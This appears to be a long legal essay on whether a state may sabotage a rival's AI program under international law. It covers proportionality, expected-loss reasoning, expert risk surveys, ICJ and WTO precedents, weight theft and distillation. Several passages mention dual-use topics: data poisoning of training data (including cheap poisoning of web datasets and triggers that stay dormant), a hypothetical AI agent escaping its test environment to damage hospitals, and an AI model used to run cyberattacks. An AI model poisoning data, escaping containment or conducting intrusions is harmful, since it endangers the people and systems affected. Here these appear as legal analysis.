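Many people would find $110 trillion far too low a price for human extinction. But if extinction counts as an unlimited loss, any probability above zero produces an unlimited expected loss. A one-in-a-trillion chance would then justify shutting down B's entire economy just as fully as a one-in-ten chance. Every response would pass this test, but Article 51 is meant to limit responses. The calculation also has no defined answer, because a war between nuclear powers carries some chance of extinction too, and A would have to subtract one unlimited loss from another.

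The economist Martin Weitzman described a similar difficulty in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much consumption a society should give up today to have slightly more in an uncertain future. Economists generally assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In one common version of the model, it is worth 100 times as much to people living on a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people living on a hundredth. Very bad futures can therefore dominate the calculation unless their probability falls fast enough, as they get worse, to offset the rising value of an extra dollar.

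Weitzman argued that the probabilities may fall too slowly to offset the growing severity of the disasters. People have to estimate the odds of a disaster from limited experience, and they cannot exclude the possibility that the world is far more variable than it has seemed so far. This gives the distribution of outcomes what statisticians call a "fat tail". Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, and so on. Each step is ten times less likely than the one before, but an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people at that level. Each step therefore adds ten times as much as the previous one to the expected value of an extra dollar, which grows without end. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

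He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on prevention. Setting a floor below which consumption cannot fall, or putting a finite value on human survival, gives a finite answer, but that answer depends heavily on the floor or value one chooses.

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that a society would pay almost any price to avoid an extremely small chance of extinction. Real societies do not behave like this, since they spend only modest sums on tracking asteroids.

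Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck gave a further reason for restraint in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). A society that faces several possible disasters cannot judge each one separately, because money spent on preventing one leaves less for the others. It may be rational not to prevent some of them, even if preventing any one would pass a cost-benefit test by itself. A government that applied the expected-loss argument to AI, engineered viruses and its neighbour's nuclear reactors would soon face this problem.

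A tribunal could follow Weitzman and set a cap, but it has no legal source for one. If it valued each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would be an expected loss of $800 billion. At $10 million a life, it would be $8 trillion. Almost any act of sabotage short of force would be proportionate to either figure. The economists were also asking how much of its own consumption a society should give up, and an answer to that would not determine how much damage it may do to another society.

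### What surveys of experts can prove

A government would probably rely on experts for the probability of a catastrophe. One of the newest sets of estimates is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a panel surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert estimate is 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant to human workers. It is 10 per cent if AI progresses rapidly enough to match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks.

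The forecasts for 2030 are much lower. The median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by then at 0.08 per cent in the slow scenario and 1 per cent in the rapid one. A state that wants to act now because of the 10 per cent figure is therefore responding mostly to possible catastrophes after 2030, many of which would involve AI programs that do not exist yet.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked a different question and got higher numbers. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts from many countries over three rounds, in which participants saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. The panel considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, assuming that governments and companies took no additional measures against them. On average it gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of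 causing catastrophic harm, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. That interval covers only the uncertainty in the panel's average. Individual experts may differ far more, and the whole panel may be wrong.

The threshold for "catastrophic" explains much of the gap between the two surveys. Saeri and colleagues included harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If A multiplied their 21.5 per cent by its own figure of $110 trillion, it would get an expected loss of about $24 trillion. With the survey's minimum financial loss of $100 billion, it would get $21.5 billion. The first calculation is a mistake because it multiplies the probability of one event by the loss from another. An official could easily make this mistake in a government memo, especially since people who estimate the odds of AI "doom" do not all mean the same thing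 by it, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyses an older survey that shows the extent of disagreement most clearly. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" from future AI advances. The median was 5 per cent, the mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. For a loss of $110 trillion, that range gives an expected loss between zero and $77 trillion. Using the mean instead of the median raises the expected loss from $5.5 trillion to about $17.8 trillion.

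More careful forecasting has not removed the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 in which participants debated their estimates and had incentives to be accurate. Hadshar reports that AI experts gave a 12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 2.13 per cent. AI is unlikely to settle the matter for governments either. When Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, their answers clustered around 10 per cent, but he thinks these probably repeat what people have already written.

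Surveys like these help A in one respect, because they show that its fear is not eccentric. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another recent survey in which more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Most respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expect systems resembling artificial general intelligence within a few years. If B had promised to take precautions and broken the promise, A could cite this evidence to argue that the breach was grave because experts regarded the danger as real.

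The surveys asked about AI in general, so they cannot prove how dangerous B's program is. To estimate the effect of its operation from a general figure, A would need to know what share of the risk comes from B's program, how much of that share is due to B's breach, and how much of that the sabotage would remove. Suppose the overall risk is 10 per cent and the three fractions are a fifth, a tenth and a quarter. The operation then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000, which is worth $55 billion if the loss is $110 trillion. That easily exceeds $10 billion of damage, though it may not outweigh the added risk of war. If each fraction is five times smaller, the benefit drops to $440 million. No survey supports either set of fractions, so the result would depend on which assumptions A chose.

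### Necessity and the feared damage to the Danube

International courts have seldom had to weigh a disaster that might never happen. The International Court of Justice came close in the Danube case, in considering Hungary's defence of necessity. That defence requires a "grave and imminent peril", so the Court had to say how certain a future harm must be before a state may break its obligations in order to prevent that harm.

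The International Court of Justice readily accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in protecting the natural environment around the project. It also accepted that the project's effects were seriously uncertain, but held in paragraph 54 that uncertainties alone could not establish a peril. Because a peril is a risk, the damage need not have occurred, but the risk must be "duly established at the relevant point in time", and "mere apprehension" is not enough.

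In the same paragraph, the Court said that a peril far in the future might still count as imminent if its realization was already "certain and inevitable". For example, a slow poison in a reservoir would qualify if chemists could show that it was bound to reach the taps in 30 years. State A could use this to answer the objection that an AI catastrophe is years away, but not the objection that it may never come, because even the 10 per cent estimate leaves a 90 per cent chance that it will not.

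The Court found that the threats from the reservoir upstream of Nagymaros were mostly long-term and uncertain, in part because the two governments had not yet settled how intensively they would run the power station. Erosion of the riverbed downstream was a more pressing danger, since it threatened the wells that supplied Budapest. But dredging for building materials had already deepened that stretch before 1980, so the dam could not be the only cause. Hungary could also have regularly added gravel to the river or treated the water, and the higher cost of these options did not entitle it to ignore them.

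At Gabčíkovo, Hungary feared slow changes in the groundwater. A committee of its Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after the works were complete. The Court treated this as evidence that nobody had established a definite peril. "However 'grave' it might have been", it wrote, the danger was hard to regard as certain enough to be imminent.

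That remark is the clearest judicial answer to the expected-loss argument. The Court treated gravity and imminence as separate conditions and required both, whereas in an expected-loss calculation a tenfold increase in the size of the loss makes up for a tenfold drop in its probability. The Court did not decide which government's scientists were right, because Hungary would have lost either way.

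The Court's approach arguably works badly for irreversible harm. The Hungarian scientists wanted to watch the finished project for five years, and if the groundwater had deteriorated, the two governments could have released more water into the old riverbed. A state that watched an uncontrollable AI system for five years might have no such remedy. The ILC was later somewhat more lenient. In its commentary on the final necessity article, it wrote that some uncertainty about the future does not necessarily rule out the defence, provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. This helps a state with good evidence of a probable disaster, but probably not one whose experts put the probability anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent.

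The Court also rejected the plea because, even if a state of necessity had existed in 1989, Hungary had helped to bring it about. Hungary had agreed to the project in 1977 after many studies, and early in 1989 it had asked to speed up the works, which it then suspended three months later. A government that was itself racing to build advanced AI would face a similar objection if it claimed that its rival's program had created an emergency.

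A could argue that a countermeasure should require less certainty than a plea of necessity. Necessity lets a state harm an innocent party, while the target of a countermeasure has broken the law and can end the pressure by complying. This distinction is reasonable when A is responding to the breach itself, but less persuasive when most of A's claimed injury is a disaster that B may never cause. Even Vereshchetin, in his dissent, gave little weight to Hungary's potential losses.

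### Speculative losses in trade disputes

Trade arbitrators do put figures on injuries. If a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) loses a case and does not comply, the winner can ask permission to retaliate, and arbitrators settle any dispute about the amount. The legal and economic study *United States – Anti-Dumping Act of 1916* quotes the governing rule that the level of retaliation must be "equivalent" to the level of the loss, which is stricter than "commensurate". Trade law also has its own procedure, in which arbitrators set the limit before the winner retaliates and the state that objects to the proposed amount has to show that it is too high. The arbitrators' decisions are therefore only an analogy, but they show how experienced adjudicators deal with a loss that nobody can measure.

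The 1916 Act allowed American companies to sue importers who sold goods in the United States far below their normal price with the intent to harm an American industry. A company that won could recover three times its losses. The WTO found that the Act broke its rules, and the United States did not repeal it in time. The European Communities, as the European Union was then known in the WTO, asked to retaliate with a similar law aimed at American goods.

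According to a summary by Japan's trade ministry, METI (2004), the arbitrators objected that the European proposal had no upper limit in money or volume. They rejected the argument that a copy of the American law was automatically equivalent to it, since identical laws can have different economic effects. They also rejected the United States' contention that the Europeans had lost nothing.

The arbitrators still had to decide which losses to count. The Act's existence may have deterred some European companies from selling in the United States, or led them to charge more. The arbitrators refused to include this "chilling effect". They wanted information that was "credible, factual, and verifiable", and allowed the Europeans to count what their companies had to pay under final court judgments and settlements. If there were more judgments or settlements later, the Europeans could raise their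 retaliation to match.

A chilling effect is a much more ordinary harm than an AI catastrophe. Any company that stayed out of the American market because of the Act had already lost sales, even if nobody could say how many. The arbitrators left the chilling effect out because they had no reliable way to verify it. They accounted for future losses by letting the permitted retaliation grow as those losses occurred. This method is sensible for lawsuits, which arrive one at a time, but useless for a single disaster after which nobody could adjust the retaliation.

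A dispute between Antigua and Barbuda and the United States shows how much can depend on the starting assumption. The WTO had found that American restrictions on online gambling from abroad broke US commitments on trade in services. Antigua claimed $3.443 billion a year, but in December 2007 the arbitrators awarded it $21 million.

Most of the difference came from a disagreement about what would have happened if the United States had complied. Antigua assumed that American customers would have had access to all of its online gambling. The arbitrators thought that the United States could plausibly have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races, which would have been far less profitable for Antigua, and they calculated its losses on that basis.

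Asking the same question would reduce most claims based on a feared AI catastrophe. If B breaks a duty to give 60 days' notice of a training run, it could have complied by giving notice and then training the same system. A can therefore count only the risk added by the missing notice. Suppose that 60 days of questions and precautions would have removed 5 per cent of the risk. A's expected loss from the breach is then $550 million, which is 5 per cent of the $11 billion expected loss from the disaster as a whole. If the treaty banned the run altogether, A could attribute the run's entire risk to the breach, because compliance would have meant no run.

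### Proof, and the cost of a mistaken forecast

A state that relies on countermeasures as a defence normally has to prove that another state broke an obligation, that it was injured by the breach, and that its response was commensurate with the injury. International courts have no single standard of proof, but they tend to require stronger evidence for more serious accusations. In the Bosnian genocide case, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity.

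The *Oil Platforms* case shows how demanding this can be. The United States had to show that Iran laid the mine that damaged its warship. Investigators had found other mines in the area with serial numbers that matched known Iranian ones. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A government accusing a rival of a dangerous AI program would seldom have evidence this strong.

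Standards of proof apply to forecasts too, though people easily confuse the strength of the evidence with the size of the risk. A can prove that there was a risk without proving that a catastrophe was certain. It could try to show, with strong evidence, that B's program had a 1 per cent chance of causing one. An engineer can give that kind of evidence for a type of valve that has failed in 1 per cent of 10,000 tests, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. Conitzer argues that people do not yet even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement.

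A would also struggle to find out what B was doing. Satellites can photograph a data center and its power lines, and customs records may reveal chip purchases, so A could estimate how much computing power B has. But A could not tell from outside whether the machines were training a new model or answering customers' questions, let alone what B was training the model to do and whether B's engineers could still stop it. B might keep its best system in-house, and a new training method can be a few pages of code, which satellites cannot detect. Spies or defectors might fill some of these gaps, but A may be unwilling to expose them in court, and B can claim that a stolen document is forged.

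The Court has made some allowance for victims who lack access to evidence. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters blew up under two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Because Britain could not investigate freely on Albanian territory, the Court's 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment allowed it to rely more on inference and circumstantial evidence. The Court found that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. State A could ask for the same latitude, but the Court still required the inferences to leave no room for reasonable doubt, and they concerned explosions that had already happened. A would have to infer what B's program was doing and then what it would do next.

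Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose 10 of B's 200 large training runs are dangerous. A's analysts identify nine of them, but also wrongly flag one in ten of the harmless runs, which is 19 runs. If A sabotages every run its analysts flag, it hits 28 targets, about two-thirds of them harmless. A might still think this worthwhile because it stopped nine dangerous runs, but the owners of the 19 harmless runs would disagree.

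A state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so A is legally responsible for those 19 mistakes. If B had committed no breach, A's sabotage is unlawful, and A must stop it and compensate B. The main reason for this rule is that A judges its own case, and no court checks its evidence first. If a sincere belief that B had committed a breach were enough to make the sabotage lawful, B would bear the losses from A's errors, and A would have less reason to check its intelligence before acting.

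A mistaken forecast of catastrophe does not always defeat A's defence. If B did break a treaty and A's response was proportionate to that breach alone, the mistake does not weaken the defence. It matters if A needed the forecast to make its response look proportionate. A may also never learn whether its forecast was right. If the sabotage works and no catastrophe follows, A and B will disagree about whether the sabotage prevented one.

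A more lenient rule would excuse a reasonable mistake. Its supporters could argue that B contributed to the mistake by hiding its program, and that a state that refuses inspections should bear some of the risk of being misjudged. This argument has some appeal, particularly where B could easily have dispelled the fear. But states have no general duty to open their laboratories to rivals, and many have legitimate secrets to protect. If a treaty did require inspections, B's refusal would itself be a breach, and A would no longer have to guess whether B had done anything wrong.

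The existing rule also leaves a desperate government with a choice. If A believes that a $10 billion operation will prevent the loss of $110 trillion, it can go ahead, accept that it may have broken the law, and pay compensation. Germany accepted responsibility in a similar way after its commander attacked Maziua because of a rumour. Until A ended the sabotage and paid, B could also take countermeasures in proportion to the injury it had actually suffered.

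## What a rival AI program may already have breached

Before State A can argue about proportionality, it has to show that State B has already broken an obligation. The ILC Articles cover what follows from a breach and leave the obligations themselves to treaties and custom. In its general commentary in the United Nations volume on state responsibility, the ILC quotes Roberto Ago, who wrote that "it is one thing to define a rule" and another to determine whether a state has violated it. Two American lawyers who looked for a breach in China's AI research found very little.

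### Corn and Jensen on sabotaging China's data

Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, who had earlier argued for looser rules on cyber countermeasures, asked in a 2024 book chapter whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI. They summarize the chapter in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*. They mainly considered data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training examples so that the model works badly.

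They began with China's own conduct. Self-defence requires an actual or imminent armed attack, and they thought AI development extremely unlikely to amount to one. They also found that in most cases AI development is not a prohibited intervention. A state intervenes unlawfully when it coerces another on a matter that international law leaves each state to decide, such as its economic policy. A country that trains a better model than its neighbour puts the neighbour at a disadvantage, but does not force it to decide anything.

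If China's research is not an unlawful intervention, as the finding above holds, the United States has no wrong to answer with countermeasures and no injury to weigh them against under Article 51. If the research were an unlawful intervention, that would "perhaps open the door" to cyber operations as countermeasures, and lawyers could then assess their proportionality.

Corn and Jensen still thought that some sabotage would be lawful. Comparing it with espionage, they argued that no rule of international law makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, so an operation is unlawful only if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on force or intervention. Data poisoning would probably not count as force, and a carefully designed operation might not coerce anyone. They added that they were not advocating such operations.

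They also pointed out that states have long sabotaged each other in peacetime. German agents blew up two million tons of war materials in New York harbour in 1916, before the United States entered the war, and in the early 1980s the United States gave the Soviet Union doctored software that led to a pipeline disaster. These episodes are better evidence that governments find sabotage useful than that they think it lawful, since governments rarely claim a right to do it.

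If Corn and Jensen are right, A needs no defence and Article 51 does not apply. A could then do B far more harm than B had ever done to anyone, as long as A stayed below the thresholds for force and coercion. This is the only way a state could lawfully sabotage an AI program without naming an injury.

The argument that sabotage breaks no rule is hard to combine with a countermeasures defence, because a countermeasure must aim to change what the other state does. For Corn and Jensen, coercion depends on what the saboteur intends, and corrupting data in order to dictate China's actions could be an unlawful intervention. The argument therefore works best for a state that wants only to make its rival's model worse. It fits MAIM poorly, because MAIM's purpose is to make a rival give up a bid for dominance. A government that sabotages a program to enforce that demand may be committing the first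 breach itself, which would give the rival a right to take countermeasures.

The argument also depends on what sovereignty means in cyberspace, though the two authors do not treat sovereignty as a separate rule in their summary. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts governments into three camps. France and the African Union, which has 55 member states, hold that a state acts unlawfully whenever it enters computer systems on another's territory without permission. Most Western governments see a violation only if the intrusion causes physical damage or a loss of functionality, or interferes with inherently governmental functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

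Under the French and African view, breaking into a laboratory's servers to corrupt its data violates sovereignty from the moment of entry. Whether it does under the usual Western view is unclear, because a poisoned model can behave normally for months until some trigger appears. An attacker may not need to break in. Kurosaki cites research showing that someone could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60. A saboteur who plants bad data on public web pages and waits for a rival to collect it never enters the rival's systems, so even the strictest view of sovereignty might not cover that.

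Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African position. If so, the room Corn and Jensen see for lawful sabotage will shrink. But A would gain something, because the rule that made its own intrusions unlawful would also make B's unlawful.

### Careless development

A government that fears a loss of control over AI would most like to show that B is developing it recklessly. To establish a breach on that basis, it would have to rely on a due diligence obligation like the one the International Court of Justice described for the climate in 2025. No international court is known to have applied such an obligation to training an AI system, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the law on attribution, liability and compensation for cross-border AI harm as underdeveloped.

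The rules are firmer for weapons. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* finds that a state can incur responsibility before it deploys a system if it fails to ensure, while developing or buying the system, that it complies with international law. For example, China is a party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state developing a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. But that review concerns questions such as whether soldiers could aim the weapon only at military targets, and it would not cover a general-purpose model that escapes its developers' control in a civilian laboratory.

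Attribution is less of a problem here than for most breaches. The duty is to supervise, so B can breach it by failing to regulate a private laboratory, even though the laboratory's acts are not B's own. It is harder to show how much supervision B owed. If B's companies test and guard their models about as well as A's do, A can hardly call B careless without admitting its own breach. Common practice does not settle the matter, because an entire industry can be careless, but if it is, B could make the same argument against A.

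At present A could show little injury from B's carelessness apart from exposure to a risk. That would change if, for example, an AI agent being tested in B escaped its test environment and disabled computers in A's hospitals, which then spent $30 million restoring them. A could argue that the breach was grave because the agent might have done far worse. That would support a response somewhat above $30 million, but A would still be responding to the accident that happened.

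### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the file containing them has the model. If B's intelligence service breaks into a laboratory in A and takes the weights, the theft is clearly B's act, because under Article 4 of the ILC Articles a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs. But international law has no clear rule against the theft.

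The victim's system keeps working after the theft, so most Western governments would find no violation of sovereignty. The theft does not force A's government to change any decision, so it is not an intervention either. A can claim a breach only on the view that the entry itself is unlawful. Kurosaki applies this to a joint military AI project of Britain, the United States and Australia. If an adversary stole the project's training data, Britain would have no clear ground for calling the theft a violation of sovereignty, and so no basis for countermeasures. It could use only lawful unfriendly acts or a doubtful plea of necessity.

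Kurosaki calls this a paradox because Britain and the United States resisted a strict rule that would have limited their own hacking, and they now have valuable AI systems that the rule would protect. American officials suspected China of stealing the background-investigation files of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, a theft that came to light in 2015. A former director of the CIA and NSA called it "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki argues that a government could not dismiss the theft of model weights so easily, because the thief gets the capability itself instead of information about it. He also notes that the United States put export controls on advanced weights on national security grounds, though it withdrew those controls in May 2025.

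This is a good reason for Washington to change its position, but it does not show that the law has already changed. A government can guard an asset at home without declaring that foreign spies break international law when they take it. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi said that neither state would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for competitive advantage. Lawyers generally treat that as a political promise, so breaking it would not by itself justify a countermeasure.

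If A establishes a breach, it can show a real injury. Suppose a company in A spent $2 billion training the model and will lose $600 million in sales to products built on the stolen copy. The company still has its model, so the $600 million is the better measure of its loss. A may claim for a loss that another state's wrongful act causes to one of A's companies. If armed forces relied on the model, A could also claim a loss of security, which would be much harder to price.

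### Copying a model through its outputs

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies reported that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from these models, partly through proxy services that hid where the requests came from.

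China rejected the accusation (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026) and warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). Governments often use that word for any kind of retaliation, but in the legal sense China could take countermeasures only in response to an American breach, and refusing to serve Chinese customers is normally lawful.

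The American case has a similar gap. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies broke American developers' terms of use. Those terms are private contracts, and a company that breaks them does not put its government in breach of international law. Trade law offers a stronger basis for a claim, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect trade secrets. But a model's answers may not be secrets when the developer sells them to the public, and a member with a complaint must use the WTO's own procedure.

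Attribution is just as difficult. The agencies wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Under Article 8 of the ILC Articles, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Awareness alone is not enough. Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible by acknowledging private conduct and adopting it as its own. Iran did this in 1979, when its leaders endorsed the militants' seizure of the American embassy and kept the hostages. China, by contrast, has denied the accusation.

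Awareness matters more under the rule from the *Corfu Channel* case, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The United States could argue that China knew what the companies were doing and let them continue. But it would also have to show that the copying violated its own rights, and so far it has pointed to American companies' contractual rights.

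The injury is also hard to measure. If the companies took 50 billion tokens and the usual price was $15 per million, the tokens would have cost $750,000, and the companies paid for some of them, since the agencies describe bulk purchases of premium subscriptions. The larger loss is commercial, because the copying let Chinese developers build competing models sooner and more cheaply. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published disclosures do not quantify how much distillation contributes to China's overall AI sector. The advisory says that copying significantly cuts development time and cost, but those savings are the Chinese companies' gain, and Article 51 starts with what the injured state lost.

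American companies can protect themselves without needing a legal defence. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that they "subtly alter responses" to customers they suspect of copying their models, so that the copies are worth less. This is in effect data poisoning, but the company does it on its own servers, to a customer who requested the responses, and no state has to break an obligation.

### Why a theft does not justify a response to the catastrophe

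Suppose A can prove that B's intelligence service stole the weights and that the theft was unlawful. A's main worry is that B will use the weights to build a superintelligence that nobody can control. A wants to measure its response against that disaster, arguing that the theft made it possible.

Causation is one obstacle. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) separates factual causation (whether the harm would have happened anyway) from legal causation (whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility). If B had an AI program before the theft, it would probably have reached the dangerous stage later on its own, so the theft caused only the acceleration. For the disaster to happen, B must also decide to train a successor, run it without adequate controls and fail to stop it in time, and each of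 these steps weakens the legal link to the theft.

A must also end its countermeasures once B complies, as in the example of the missing notice. Here, B complies by deleting the stolen copies and compensating A, even if B goes on to build a superintelligence from its own research.

A has a better argument if the stolen model is dangerous. Kurosaki notes that a thief who has the weights can remove the developer's safeguards. If A kept the model behind strict controls because it could help someone design a biological weapon, then the theft directly caused the loss of control over it. This would make the breach more serious and support a stronger response. The response would still have to concern what B stole, so disabling B's copies of the weights would match the wrong closely, while disabling every large computer in B would not.

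### Cyber operations and coercion carried out with AI

The clearest breaches would come from how B uses its AI. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organizations worldwide and had succeeded in a few cases. The model carried out most of the operation, and people stepped in at a few decisions. If B's agents direct such an operation, it is legally B's even though software carried out the steps. Depending on its effects, it may violate sovereignty or the ban on intervention.

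Here the injured state can put a figure on its loss. If an AI-run intrusion shuts a port for two days and costs $40 million, that is a familiar kind of injury under Article 51. A may choose B's AI program as the target of its response, but the size of the response depends on the $40 million and the gravity of the attack. The 2025 case is also a poor argument for disabling a Chinese AI program in particular, because the model involved was American.

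Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States links to the Chinese government, broke into American critical infrastructure, apparently to be able to disrupt it in a future crisis. The victims had to spend money searching their networks and replacing equipment, but the blackout they feared has not occurred. Whether the intrusions were unlawful depends again on which view of sovereignty one accepts. A rival's AI program raises a similar problem, except that a laboratory training a model at home has not entered anyone else's systems, as Volt Typhoon did.

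B could breach international law through coercion without causing any damage. If B used a lead in AI to threaten an attack unless A gave up territory, the threat alone would violate the UN Charter. If B threatened to shut down A's banks unless A changed its government, that would be a strong case of prohibited intervention. These rules cover part of the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, but only once B makes a demand.

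### When every state faces the same danger

Even if B has committed a breach, A may face the objection that B did not wrong it in particular. This is most likely if B breaks a duty that it owes to all states, which is how the International Court described climate obligations in 2025. Under Article 42 of the ILC Articles, a state is injured by the breach of such a duty if the breach "specially affects" it. The ILC gives the example of a state whose beaches are fouled when another state pollutes the high seas. Every state may object to the pollution, but this one is specially affected because it suffers damage that the others do not.

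An AI system that might kill everyone threatens all states alike, so none of them is specially affected. The rule has a practical purpose, though it seems perverse that a wider danger makes it harder for any one state to claim the injury as its own. If a shared risk made every state an injured state, almost 200 governments could each take countermeasures against B, even if they had lost nothing.

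The result may differ for a strategic monopoly. If B's AI could track nuclear submarines, the states that rely on them would lose their deterrent, while Uruguay would lose much less. A nuclear rival could reasonably claim that it was specially affected. It would still have to identify a rule that B had broken, and the law does not generally forbid a state from becoming stronger than its rivals.

Article 48 gives states that are not injured a more limited role. When B breaks an obligation it owes to everyone, any of them may demand that it stop, ask for assurances against repetition and call for reparation to the victims. Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures" to these ends. The word "lawful" leaves open whether they may take countermeasures, a question that was controversial in 2001.

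State practice has grown since then. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments that Russia had not attacked froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's assets, and many lawyers defend the freeze as a countermeasure on Ukraine's behalf. This helps A's case, but Ukraine had already suffered an enormous injury against which to measure the freeze. If non-injured states acted against a dangerous AI program before any accident, there would be no victim's loss against which to measure their countermeasures.

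A treaty could solve this problem through the other part of Article 42. Some obligations work only if everyone keeps them, and the ILC's examples include disarmament treaties. If one party secretly builds the forbidden weapon, it radically changes the position of all the others, who gave up their own weapons in return. Under Article 42, each of them counts as injured. A treaty limit on AI training would very probably be such an obligation.

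### The lack of a binding limit

As of early December 2026, no publicly known international agreement sets a binding limit on training AI systems. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds its parties to manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit training. European Union law imposes duties on the developers of the largest models sold in the EU market, but those duties are not obligations that China or the United States owes to another state.

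According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China and the United States agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The statements it quotes contain no limit on training. If the promise of a channel is binding and B stays silent after an accident, A could complain that it was not warned, but the injury would be modest.

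In November President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. A spoken agreement can bind states if they intend it to, but nothing public shows that the two governments intended this one to be binding. Even a binding agreement would leave B free to train whatever AI it liked, because it would restrict only how armed forces use AI.

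Other proposals are at an earlier stage. In September, several leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, and asked for practical solutions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree to limit what their systems can do until they can understand and monitor them better. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, replies that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them. Such limits also have a legal weakness, because if a company in B breaks a promise it made to other companies, B has not broken a promise to A.

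### What the draft treaty would change

The most detailed model of a binding limit is a treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It is written for a coalition led by the United States and China, but they concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

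The draft measures a training run by its total arithmetic operations. It prohibits runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The upper limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about four times as many operations. States would also have to keep any cluster larger than 16 high-end chips in a monitored facility, and could not carry out research aimed at superintelligence.

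Under these rules, B would be in breach long before a catastrophe. Suppose that B secretly uses 100,000 chips, each of which performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. Together they perform 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> per second and pass the limit after 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. A run 100 times larger than the limit would take 23 days. The breach would therefore be complete on the first day, and A would have some time to respond before the run ended. The draft's dispute resolution procedure, which gives B 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, would fit within those 23 days.

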